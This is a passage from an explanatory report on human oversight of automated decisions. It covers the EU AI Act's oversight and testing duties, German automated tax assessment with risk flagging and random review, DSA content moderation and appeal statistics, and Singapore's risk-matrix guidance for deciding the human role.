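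The waiver could also remove the requirement for even one person to confirm a match, rather than just reducing the number from two. The overseer must still be able to disregard a match, but nothing else in Article 14 requires confirmation before anyone acts on it. Other rules may provide some protection. Article 26, for instance, bars the police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a search of recorded material.

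On balance, the objection seems stronger than the case for the waiver, at least in this broad form. Urgency justifies acting before the second check, but it rarely justifies skipping it. A lone officer could stop a traveller after one confirmation, and a colleague elsewhere could look at the images before anyone refuses entry. Since the waiver applies only where the law treats the requirement as disproportionate, national parliaments could still limit it to cases of this kind, although protection would then vary between countries.

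### Can anyone check "commensurate"?

An inspector who visits the asylum office can see whether the tool has a stop button, but will find it much harder to judge whether the oversight is commensurate with the risks. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to assess this.

One is a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. This is cheap enough for small companies to manage. But an office could tick every item and still miss most errors. The list could also grow indefinitely, since one can always add another item about the overseer's skills or the length of a shift.

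The other way is to test the overseers. Researchers give them a system to monitor for a set time, then measure how often they notice bad outputs and correct them properly. This measures the outcome the law is meant to produce, but it needs people who know how to run such studies, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. It's also unclear how often to repeat the test when the software or the staff change.

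Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by running a test where a checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always justify its approach afterwards as the best possible one.

AESIA's guide describes a version of the empirical test that takes fairly little effort, much like the planted errors that the Dutch data protection authority proposed. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode, which might suggest an aid payment that doesn't fit a family's income. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a wrong decision. But officials who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than they do in an ordinary week, so the results may overstate how well they usually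 catch errors.

Even a perfect test wouldn't determine how many errors are acceptable. If an aid office makes 10,000 decisions a year and 2 percent are wrong, there are 200 errors. If the test shows that officials catch 60 percent of them, 80 families still get the wrong amount. Article 14 sets no standard for deciding whether 80 is acceptable, or whether it would be acceptable for small grants but not for large ones. When the disagreement is about fairness, people may dispute even the number of errors because, as Langer and colleagues note, they define fairness in ways that no system can satisfy all at once.

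An inspector could compare an organisation's systems and ask why a riskier one gets less oversight, or ask what changed after the organisation found that its reviewers were missing errors. These questions wouldn't establish the right amount of oversight, but they would expose some of the worst arrangements.

The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard on human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. If the EU publishes such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

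*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body DIN's edition of the draft, came out in August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. It divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has clauses on how quickly a person must react, overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. For biometric matches, it covers ways to keep reviewers independent and prevent the use of unreviewed matches. A companion draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers recording who the reviewers were.

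These clauses address many of the right problems, and requiring tests for automation bias would be a real improvement on telling people about it. But according to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the British standards body BSI, the document is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service and isn't specific to any sector, so it seems unlikely to specify how many files an asylum officer should check.

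The Commission's non-binding guidelines don't answer the question either, because they cover only whether a system is high-risk. They were due by February 2026, but the draft appeared only in May, and the consultation ran until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements.

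### When the duties apply

The missing standards are one reason for the postponement. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

The EU changed the dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun. The new timetable is as follows.

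| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, but not those for high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
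| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as credit, policing and asylum |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The duties in Article 14, including the two-person check, and the impact assessment in Article 27 therefore do not yet apply to any high-risk system.

Many systems already in use will have even longer to comply. The Act generally does not apply to older high-risk systems unless someone significantly changes their design. Under the draft guidelines, providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The deadline is the end of 2030 for AI components of the EU's own large databases, such as Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints. An asylum office that already uses a fast-track tool might therefore run it for more than three years before the Act requires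 anyone to be able to oversee it.

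## German tax assessment: review by risk and by random sample

The AI Act largely leaves organisations to work out which decisions a person should check. German tax law is more specific. It lets software assess someone's income tax with no official involved, but requires officials to review the returns that the software flags as risky, plus a random selection of others.

The scheme began on 1 January 2017, according to the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*. Its main rules are in sections 155(4) and 88(5) of the tax code, available in English in the Federal Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal Code of Germany* (2017). In January 2026, the finance ministry of the state of Baden-Württemberg still named these sections as the legal basis, according to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026). The ministry added that it uses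 no AI to process returns automatically.

### Which returns an official sees

Section 155(4) allows a fully automated assessment as long as there is "no cause" for an official to handle the case personally. Taxpayers can create such a cause by writing anything in a field provided for this purpose on the return. A widow who isn't sure how to declare her late husband's pension can therefore get an official to look at her case before the assessment, without having to object to it afterwards.

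Section 88(5) lets the tax authorities use a risk management system, which is software that judges whether a return needs further checks. The scheme must meet at least four conditions:

- Officials fully review a sufficient number of returns drawn at random.
- Officials check the returns that the system flags.
- Officials can choose other returns for full review themselves.
- The authorities regularly check whether the system is achieving its aims.

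The law doesn't define "sufficient", and it tells the authorities to take cost-effectiveness into account.

An official examines a flagged return before the tax office issues the assessment, but usually reviews an unflagged one only if the taxpayer asks. The assessment notice must explain how to challenge the assessment. This matters because a tax office should normally hear taxpayers before it departs significantly from their return to their disadvantage, but may skip the hearing when it issues the decision automatically.

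German tax offices also have a general duty to investigate the facts of each case. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2026), the federal parliament's research service, point out that this includes facts that favour the taxpayer. The risk system is supposed to ensure that this duty is met when nobody reads the return. But its main purpose is to prevent tax evasion, and software designed to detect underpayment may miss deductions that taxpayers forgot to claim.

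### How many returns the software handles alone

Most returns still go to an official. Software handled 12.9 percent of income tax assessments without an official in 2022, 14.3 percent in 2023 and 16.7 percent in 2024, according to the federal government's answers to members of parliament in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025). Tax offices had nearly 6,900 vacant posts in 2024, which is probably one reason the authorities want the share to rise.

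In Baden-Württemberg, the rate rose from 12.61 percent in 2022 to 15.93 percent in 2024, according to the Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025), and the ministry gave a figure of 18 percent for 2025. In Berlin, it rose from 4.35 percent in 2016 to 25.34 percent in 2024, according to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (2025).

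The share of tax returns assessed automatically varies among Berlin's local offices. In 2024 it was about 20 percent in Zehlendorf and 33 percent in Marzahn-Hellersdorf, probably because some districts have more landlords and self-employed people, whose returns are harder to automate than those of someone with one salary.

### When a review is worth its cost

The reasoning behind a scheme like this can be written as a formula. Let p be the chance that the system's output is wrong, L the loss from a wrong decision and c the cost of a review. As before, s is the detection rate and f is the wrongful change rate.

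A reviewer corrects an error with probability p × s and creates one with probability (1 − p) × f. If both kinds of error cost L, a review pays when:

p·s·L − (1 − p)·f·L > c

Suppose 2 percent of assessments are wrong, officials catch half of the errors in the assessments they review, a wrong assessment costs €4,000 and a review costs €30. If officials never introduce errors into correct assessments, the average review saves 0.02 × 0.5 × €4,000 = €40, which is €10 more than it costs.

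If reviewers wrongly change 0.5 percent of the correct assessments, the loss is 0.98 × 0.005 × €4,000 = €19.60. The gain then falls to about €20, and the review no longer covers its cost.

The argument for flagging is that p varies from return to return. The table keeps the other numbers unchanged, with f at 0.5 percent.

| Chance that the output is wrong (p) | Gain from errors corrected | Loss from errors created | Result after the €30 cost |
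|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | €10 | €19.90 | −€39.90 |
| 2% | €40 | €19.60 | −€9.60 |
| 10% | €200 | €18 | +€152 |

If the software can pick out the returns with a 10 percent chance of error, officials should spend their time on those.

Higher stakes justify more review only if reviewers correct more errors than they create. In the middle row, a review would be worth its cost if a wrong assessment cost more than about €5,900. In the top row, the officials create more errors than they correct, so a larger L only increases the damage. An agency in that position needs better reviewers or more thorough checks before it needs more reviews. All these rates are invented, but experiments have measured how many errors reviewers catch in practice.

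### Does the flagging work?

The formula depends on the risk system being able to tell risky returns from safe ones. The Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg (2020), the state's audit office, found some evidence that the system helps. It could check at most seven rental properties per return, so officials handled the rental income of anyone with eight or more without its support. The auditors found clearly more errors in those cases and concluded that the system basically works.

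This is encouraging, but someone with eight properties has a more complicated return than someone with two, so officials would probably make more mistakes on it anyway. A better test would compare similar returns just above and below the limit.

Tax offices in Rhineland-Palatinate also sort cases into risk classes, based on what they know about the taxpayer. The classes are meant to control how intensively officials handle a case and to make full automation easier, according to the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021). A report that casts doubt on someone's trustworthiness can change their class, so two people with identical returns may get different amounts of scrutiny.

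This is defensible if past behaviour predicts future errors. But it can also be self-confirming, because officials who check one group more closely will find more mistakes there, including small ones they would have missed in anyone else's return.

Bavaria's auditors were much more critical of the classes there. In 2022 they found grave defects in the model, and later they recommended not using it until someone had established whether it was worth the money. The Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025) reports that by November 2024 the finance ministry had requested a way to compare how two of the classes worked. The request had been approved and passed on for a feasibility check, but the ministry had no results to report. The audit office nevertheless concluded in June 2025 that its concerns had largely been met, which seems lenient.

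### What the formula leaves out

The formula suits tax fairly well because most of the harm is financial and the tax office can repay it. It works less well for rights that can't be valued in money. A person may want to be heard before the tax office accuses them of evasion, even if the accusation is correct, and no value of L represents that interest. An agency could choose a very large L for such cases, but it would then have already decided to involve a human and would only be presenting that decision as a calculation.

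The formula also doesn't account for who bears the errors. Suppose the software makes 100 mistakes a year that each cost someone €300. Each person affected loses €300 once if the mistakes fall on different people every year, but €3,000 over ten years if they always fall on the same 100 people with foreign pensions. The total is the same, so the formula gives the same amount of review, although the second pattern is much more unfair and may amount to discrimination.

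Tax agencies also have to decide whose losses count when they choose which cases to review. The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) examined cases with processing errors, including failures to clarify the facts. The tax was more than €184,000 too low in some and almost €9,000 too high in others. The state lost about twenty times as much as taxpayers did, so an agency that wants to maximise revenue would have its reviewers look almost entirely for underpayments. But €500 matters much more to a pensioner than to the treasury, and the pensioner may not know that she has overpaid.

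### Why officials also need a random sample

Suppose the software flags 100,000 of a million tax returns and officials find errors in 10,000 of them. Officials can't tell from this whether the flags are useful, because they haven't checked the other 900,000 returns. The flags are excellent if only 900 of those contain errors, but if 90,000 do, the error rate is the same in both groups and the agency could have found as many errors by picking returns at random.

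A random sample can distinguish these situations because it can include unflagged returns. It can also reveal a type of error that nobody thought to program a flag for.

The sample doesn't need to be large. If an error affects 1 percent of returns, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected return (1 − 0.99^300). This holds for a small town or the whole country, provided the sample is a small fraction of all returns.

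Finding one example shows that a problem exists, but gives only a rough idea of how common it is. The 95 percent figure also holds only if officials recognise the error whenever they see it. If they notice it only half the time, the chance of finding one falls to about 78 percent, and they would need to check about 600 returns to raise it back to 95 percent.

Bavaria's auditors found that officials were processing randomly selected cases poorly. This isn't very surprising, because most of these returns contain nothing interesting, and a busy official may see them as a distraction from the flagged ones. But it is worrying, because careless checks make the automated system look more accurate than it is.

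The Bavarian ministry considered special quality assurance teams for the random cases, but decided against them because there was no evidence from across the states that they improved the work. The auditors replied that only one state, North Rhine-Westphalia, had such teams, so nobody could expect such evidence. The ministry later covered the subject at a conference for managers and in training courses. That may help, but planting some returns with known errors among the random cases would show whether it did.

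A random sample of all taxpayers can also miss problems in small groups. If 1 percent of taxpayers have a foreign pension, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them, too few to detect an error that affects a tenth of that group. The agency would need a separate random sample from the group.

Reviewing a random tax return rarely recovers its cost, since most returns are low-risk. The benefit comes from fixing the faults that the reviews uncover. Suppose 300 full reviews cost €100 each, or €30,000 altogether, and uncover a software fault that costs 10,000 people €400 a year each. Correcting it would save them €4 million a year. But someone has to analyse the results and change the system. In September 2025 Berlin still hadn't introduced a software module for analysing the automated share of returns, because it lacked staff and had more urgent tasks.

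### Keeping the risk rules secret

The tax authorities must not publish details of the risk system if doing so could endanger the consistency and lawfulness of taxation. If people knew, for example, that the software checked work expenses only above €1,000, some would claim €990 to avoid a check.

Random review reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. Someone who knows the threshold can't rule out a check, but a 1 percent chance of one may not worry them much. Some secrecy therefore seems justified.

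Before the plan became law, two judges, Lutter and Kreth (2015), criticised it on behalf of the German judges' association. They objected to both the secret risk systems and the secret instructions on how thoroughly officials should investigate certain types of case. They thought the arrangement moved too much power from parliament to the executive. Parliament normally expects the authorities to apply a tax law to everyone, but a secret threshold can mean that the authorities don't enforce part of it.

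The secrecy is easier to accept because the hidden rules determine who gets a closer look, not how much tax people owe. The tax law is public, so taxpayers can check the calculation, whereas the woman refused credit in the SCHUFA case couldn't check the score that decided her application. Secret selection can still cause harm, for example if the software repeatedly selects people from one neighbourhood, and they would have great difficulty proving it.

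A reasonable compromise is to keep the details of the risk systems from the public but let independent auditors inspect them. The audit offices have criticised these systems publicly without revealing how to evade them. But they are mainly concerned with public money, so someone should also check how the systems affect different groups of taxpayers.

The authorities could publish more. The federal government gives only a national figure for automated assessments because it may not release a state's figures without that state's consent. But Berlin published the share of assessments that were automated at each of its tax offices, which seems unlikely to help anyone evade tax. Results of random reviews, such as the percentage of unflagged returns with an error, would be even more useful because outsiders could use them to judge the system without knowing what triggers a flag.

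### Where officials have discretion

German law is stricter for most other administrative decisions. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision allows it and officials have no discretion or margin of judgement. Officials have discretion when the law lets them choose between several lawful outcomes, such as granting or refusing an exception.

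This test depends on the nature of the decision, not on its consequences. An authority can automate a large demand for money if the law sets the amount, but it may need an official to decide on a permit for a market stall if the law leaves the choice open. The rule makes more sense as a response to what Wimmer and Doneda call a failure of delegation, where people give a machine a judgement it shouldn't make.

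Ponce Solé, a professor of administrative law in Barcelona, defends a similar limit in *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial* (2024). He calls the area that machines should not take over a "reserve of humanity". AI could help officials there, but a human would have to make the judgement.

He accepts that AI can process more information than people and may avoid some of their biases and inconsistency. But he thinks each main type of AI has a problem with discretion. Software with preprogrammed rules makes discretion rigid, although discretion is meant to respond to the particular case. Statistical systems lack human empathy and can't reason abductively, from incomplete evidence to the most likely explanation.

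He also argues from the right to good administration, which requires officials to hear the people affected, consider the relevant factors and give reasons. Since humans and AI currently make decisions in different ways, he would apply the precautionary principle and keep full automation out of discretionary decisions for now.

The argument about abduction is weaker now than when Ponce Solé made it, because current AI models regularly work out likely explanations from incomplete evidence. He explicitly tied his conclusion to the technology of the time. The argument about empathy is stronger if it concerns legitimacy. A family asking for mercy may want the decision to come from someone who could be in their position, however good the machine's answer is. The argument from precaution is less convincing by itself, because slow and inconsistent human decisions also harm people.

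The main argument against strictly reserving discretionary decisions for officials is that rules can structure some discretion. A ministry often issues guidelines so that officials treat similar cases alike. If the guidelines completely settle a case, the official only applies them, and it isn't obvious what human involvement adds.

The German tax code already lets software attach additional terms to an assessment, such as a reservation that the office can revise it later, if those terms follow general instructions from the finance ministries.

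But guidelines can't anticipate every case. The tax code also lets officials reduce a tax bill when collecting the full amount would be unfair in the individual case. A ministry could write a rule for people who lost their homes in a flood, but it would be much harder to write one that covers every family like the one with the grandmother in the housing benefit example.

A tax office could sensibly automate the cases that guidelines clearly settle and give everyone an easy way to tell an official why their case is different. The German tax return has a field that roughly serves this purpose. The official would need the power to make exceptions, and the office should also review some cases at random, because many people with a good reason for an exception won't know they can ask for one.

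## Online platforms: user settings, automated moderation and human appeals

German tax officials check a risky return before the tax office issues the assessment. On large online platforms, software usually removes a post first, and a person looks at it only if someone complains.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 allows this order but attaches duties to each stage. A platform may remove content automatically if it gives the user reasons, but it may not leave a complaint about the removal entirely to software. Users also get some control over their recommendations. The Act is therefore a good test of review on request, and of Wimmer and Doneda's idea that giving users a say in configuring a system can justify less human oversight.

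### One photograph, from removal to restoration

In December 2025 a Czech photographer of artistic nudes challenged Facebook's removal of a picture of a nude person with both nipples blurred in line with Facebook's rules. The case appears in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

Software probably made the first decision, since it carried out 94 percent of Facebook's removals for adult nudity and sexual activity in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The software detects copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules, and uses AI to assess new material. It can remove a post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer.

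When the software removes a post directly, no person sees it at that stage. Meta's staff oversee the tool itself. Before launching a new tool, they run it without letting it act on posts and check what it would have done. After launch, they audit random samples and watch for unusual numbers of removals, appeals and reversals. They can also retire a faulty tool.

The photographer then receives a statement of reasons. Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires the statement to arrive by the date the restriction starts and to disclose any use of automation. The same duty applies when a platform demotes a post, cuts off someone's earnings or suspends an account, but it does not cover deceptive high-volume commercial content. To try to change the decision, the photographer must complain.

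The complaint goes to the platform, where someone can restore the picture. Article 20(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. The word "supervision" doesn't specify how closely staff must look, but if they approved the software's recommendations without reading them, the platform would probably breach the rule if courts read "solely" as strictly here as they do in data protection law.

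If the platform refuses, Article 21 lets the user go to a certified outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which charges users nothing. Its reviewers examined the photo, disagreed with the removal and recommended showing the picture only to adults. Their decisions aren't binding, but Meta restored the photo in March 2026.

At each stage a person reviews the case more closely, but each stage takes time, and after the first removal the process continues only if the user persists. A delay of about three months may be tolerable for an art photograph, but a post announcing a demonstration next Saturday would be useless by then.

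Reviewers also have limited power over the rules. In the first half of 2025, 99 percent of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). A reviewer therefore mostly checks whether the platform applied its rule correctly. Article 14 requires platforms to consider freedom of expression when they enforce their terms, but an appeal will give little help to a photographer whose only objection is that the nudity rule is too strict.

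### How much the software decides

Platforms must send their statements of reasons to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. In September 2026 the database showed 3.8 billion statements from the previous six months, 43 percent of them for fully automated decisions. This percentage is a poor guide to social media because, as Maynard points out in *DSA statements of reasons*, most entries come from Google Shopping and concern product listings.

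TikTok's own figures are more relevant to posts. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review. Facebook's share was 81 percent in the first half of 2025, but it varied greatly from rule to rule. The table uses Meta's figures for that period, and the last column shows restored posts divided by complaints.

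| Rule | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Complaints that led to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% |

Software handles most moderation where a repeated pattern or the image itself is often enough to identify a violation. People do more where the meaning depends on who is talking to whom, since "I'll kill you" may be a threat or a joke between friends. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta has been testing more advanced AI systems for enforcement, so this division may shift.

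Software also made 77 percent of Facebook's removals for child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity, so the seriousness of the content doesn't explain the pattern. In these cases, waiting for a reviewer could do more damage than a wrong removal, so the high stakes are a reason to act first and check soon afterwards.

When more than half of complaints about nudity removals succeed, Meta has a good reason to have more reviewers check those removals before anyone complains. The high success rate doesn't prove that software judges worse than people, because the rules and the people complaining differ.

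Outsiders can't easily check how much a platform automates. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the database with eight platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91 percent of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, although their reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its statements as manual but reported making those decisions on the day the content appeared, a combination the researchers find implausible.

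Platforms don't have a person review every removal because of the volume of posts. In the second half of 2025, TikTok took about 42 million measures a month on its own initiative and reported 3,674 moderators for the EU. If they all worked full time and reviewed every measure, each would have about 520 a day, or less than 50 seconds per case. If they handled only the 2.5 million monthly complaints, they would have more than 13 minutes for each.

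### Who complains and who wins

According to the European Commission, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems in the DSA's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, gives separate figures for the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Complaints per month | Fully or partly reversed | Median time to decide |
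|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2,512,718 | 46% | 1.9 hours |
| Instagram | 1,413,398 | 40% | 0.2 hours |
| Facebook | 1,082,032 | 30% | 1.1 hours |
| X | 105,156 | 6% | 104 hours |
| YouTube | 66,675 | 27% | 4 hours |
| Pinterest | 55,237 | 28% | 7.3 hours |
| LinkedIn | 24,630 | 69% | 7 hours |
| Snapchat | 21,321 | 12% | 11 hours |

About 71 percent of the complaints to X never reached a decision, so its 6 percent reversal rate doesn't show that its moderation is accurate. Where X did decide a complaint, it reversed its original decision about a fifth of the time. LinkedIn's 69 percent reversal rate is just as hard to interpret, since its first decisions may be bad or its reviews may be generous.

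Instagram decided half of its complaints within 12 minutes. A person can judge a photograph in that time, but the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati notes that the reports don't show whether people or algorithms review complaints. The public therefore can't use them to check compliance with Article 20(6), the scheme's main guarantee of human involvement.

Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of the cases in which it could review the content, and in 52 percent of those involving removed posts. These rates do not measure how often moderation is wrong in general, because few users pursue a dispute this far and those who do probably have stronger cases than most.

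The Appeals Centre Europe made 72 percent of its decisions without seeing the content. It usually asks the platform for the post and may decide for the user by default if the platform doesn't send it within 30 days. Content was missing especially often in disputes over suspended accounts. More than 5,000 of these were eligible, but the centre received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. A user can therefore win without anyone examining the case and still not get the account back.

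### Why few complaints don't mean few mistakes

Facebook removed 23.8 million posts in the first half of 2025 and received 2.25 million complaints about removals, or roughly one for every eleven. It restored about 786,000 posts after complaints, equal to 3.3 percent of the removals. These ratios are approximate because some of the complaints concerned earlier removals. They do not establish that only 3.3 percent of the removals were wrong.

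Suppose two platforms each report removing 100,000 posts, receiving 10,000 complaints and restoring 3,000 posts, and assume that their reviewers judge every complaint correctly. If 80 percent of the people with a wrongly removed post complain on the first platform but only 10 percent do on the second, the first wrongly removed 3,750 posts and the second 30,000. The second platform therefore makes eight times as many mistakes, although both report the same figures.

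People may not complain about a removal because they never notice it, can't find the complaint form or don't expect a fair answer. The Danish study mentions poor notification and unclear procedures. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's mechanisms for challenging moderation decisions didn't comply with the DSA (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). A platform with a confusing form would receive fewer complaints and so could appear more accurate.

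Meta publishes the share of automated actions that it later reversed, but warns that "not all errors are restored". For posts on Facebook, this share ranged from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 24.7 percent in Maltese. The share may be lower in Slovenian because the software makes fewer mistakes, because users complain less, or because reviewers find fewer of the mistakes. The Danish study counted one Maltese-speaking moderator for Facebook and Instagram combined.

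TikTok's figures raise a similar doubt. It reported that 97.6 percent of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct, according to Social Media Today, which leaves 2.4 percent wrong. Yet each month it reversed about 1.16 million decisions after complaints, equal to about 2.75 percent of the measures it took on its own initiative. The two percentages may cover different decisions, since users can also complain when a platform leaves up a post they reported. If they are roughly comparable, though, TikTok's error rate must be higher than it reports, because some people whose posts were wrongly removed never complain.

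Complaints from people whose posts were removed don't cover harmful posts that stayed online. The Appeals Centre sided with users in 63 percent of the disputes it could review over decisions to leave a post up. But the target of a hateful post may never see it, and so may never report it.

Random checks like those in German tax assessment would help here too. Platforms could have independent reviewers check random samples of removed posts and posts left up. If they published the results by language and rule, outsiders could estimate error rates without depending on which users complain.

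Article 15 already requires platforms to publish indicators of accuracy and possible error rates, but the figures can be hard to interpret. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported a recall (the share of rule-breaking content that its system catches) of 0.15 percent for users' content and 99.96 percent for advertisements. A difference that large suggests that YouTube measured different things in the two cases.

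### Settings for oneself and rules for others

The DSA also gives users some control over recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what they see. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters in their terms, along with any options for changing them. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed.

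Wimmer and Doneda's argument works well for this kind of choice, because a user who sorts her friends' posts by date mostly affects what she herself sees.

Article 15 requires platforms to report on complaints and automated moderation, but not on how many users change their feed settings, so it is hard to tell how many people the settings protect. Without those figures, a regulator has no good basis for treating the settings as a substitute for other safeguards, particularly given the burden the settings put on users.

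A platform's duty to protect minors still applies when they have deliberately chosen a setting themselves. TikTok lets minors make their accounts public, which may allow people without a TikTok account to see their videos. In July 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that minors' accounts fell short of the DSA's safety standards (*Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026).

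Settings do even less for users whose own content is moderated. The Czech photographer could choose what appeared in their feed, but couldn't switch off the rule that Facebook used to remove the photo. Users' control over their feeds doesn't justify less human review of moderation decisions.

User settings can sometimes make such a decision unnecessary, though. Facebook could leave the photo up and let adults choose whether to see nudity, so there would be fewer removals to review. This wouldn't work for an intimate picture posted without the subject's consent, because it harms the subject when other people choose to see it. Permissions for AI agents, which Singapore's guidance covers, can raise the same problem when an agent's actions affect people other than its user.

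### Why a little control can be misleading

There is some evidence that people are more willing to accept an algorithm when they have some control over its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to forecast students' test scores and let them choose whether to use an imperfect statistical model. Participants chose the model considerably more often when they could adjust its forecasts, even very slightly, and allowing larger adjustments made little further difference. Those who could adjust the forecasts also performed better, because they relied more on the model, which was generally more accurate than their own judgement.

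Gubaydullina and colleagues (2022) confirmed that people accept an algorithm more readily when they can adjust its output, but found that letting them influence its input had only a limited effect. Many platform settings are closer to input control, since the user picks a few preferences and the software still chooses the posts.

In the 2018 experiments, greater acceptance of the model led to more accurate forecasts only because the model was good. If it had been worse than the participants' own judgement, letting them adjust its forecasts slightly could have persuaded them to use it and make worse forecasts. A platform could add a slider that makes users feel more in control without correcting any wrong removals. If users then complained less, a platform that relies on complaints to find its mistakes would find fewer of them.

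## Singapore's frameworks: from a risk matrix to approvals for AI agents

Singapore's guidance asks organisations to decide before launch what role a person will play in a system's decisions, based on how likely the system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Large platforms, by contrast, mostly bring a person in after their software has acted. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) published the first version of the guidance in January 2019 and revised it a year later. The revision, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), is voluntary and mainly concerns machine learning that organisations use on a large scale.

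In January 2026 Singapore added a framework for AI agents, which carry out long series of actions for their users. An organisation that uses an agent has to decide which of the agent's actions need a person's approval.

### Probability and severity

Under the 2020 framework, an organisation first weighs its commercial reasons for using AI, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions, against the risks. It rates the probability and severity of harm each as high or low, which gives a four-cell matrix. The matrix helps it choose between a human in the loop, over the loop and out of the loop.

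The PDPC's worked example is an online shop that wants software to recommend food to customers based on their browsing and past purchases. The harm is a recommendation that doesn't meet the customer's needs. The severity is low because customers still decide whether to buy. The probability could be high or low, depending on how good the software is, but the shop can leave humans out of the loop either way. It should review this choice regularly, because the risks and social norms may change.

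So in this example, severity alone determines the human role. The PDPC doesn't assign a role to each of the other cells, so an organisation whose system rarely does harm, but does severe harm when it fails, has to decide for itself. The table adds two more decisions. The PDPC illustrates a human in the loop with a doctor who uses AI to suggest diagnoses for an unfamiliar condition. Computer Weekly reports that the Singaporean bank DBS considered the matrix for its anti-money-laundering model and chose a human over the loop.

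| Decision | Severity of harm | Probability of harm | Human's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending food in an online shop | Low | Low or high | Out of the loop |
| Diagnosing an unfamiliar condition | High | High | In the loop |
| Judging whether a bank transaction is suspicious | High | Low for any one transaction | Over the loop |

The ratings for the diagnosis and the bank transaction are debatable. Wrongly freezing a customer's account seems severe, since it may leave her unable to pay her rent. But most transactions are ordinary and a good model will pass them, so the lower probability of harm might justify the lighter human role. A simpler explanation is that a bank handles far more transactions than its staff could approve one by one.

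One could also multiply probability by severity to get an expected harm. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50,000 and a 1 in 2 chance of losing $10 both come to $5. The matrix treats these cases differently, which seems right, because half the customers can absorb a $10 loss more easily than one customer can absorb a $50,000 one.

### Reversibility, feasibility and whose harm it is

In a footnote, the PDPC lists other factors that may matter: whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether it's reversible and the person can get recourse, and whether it's feasible or meaningful for a human to take part. It gives high-speed trading and driverless vehicles as examples where a human in the loop wouldn't be practical.

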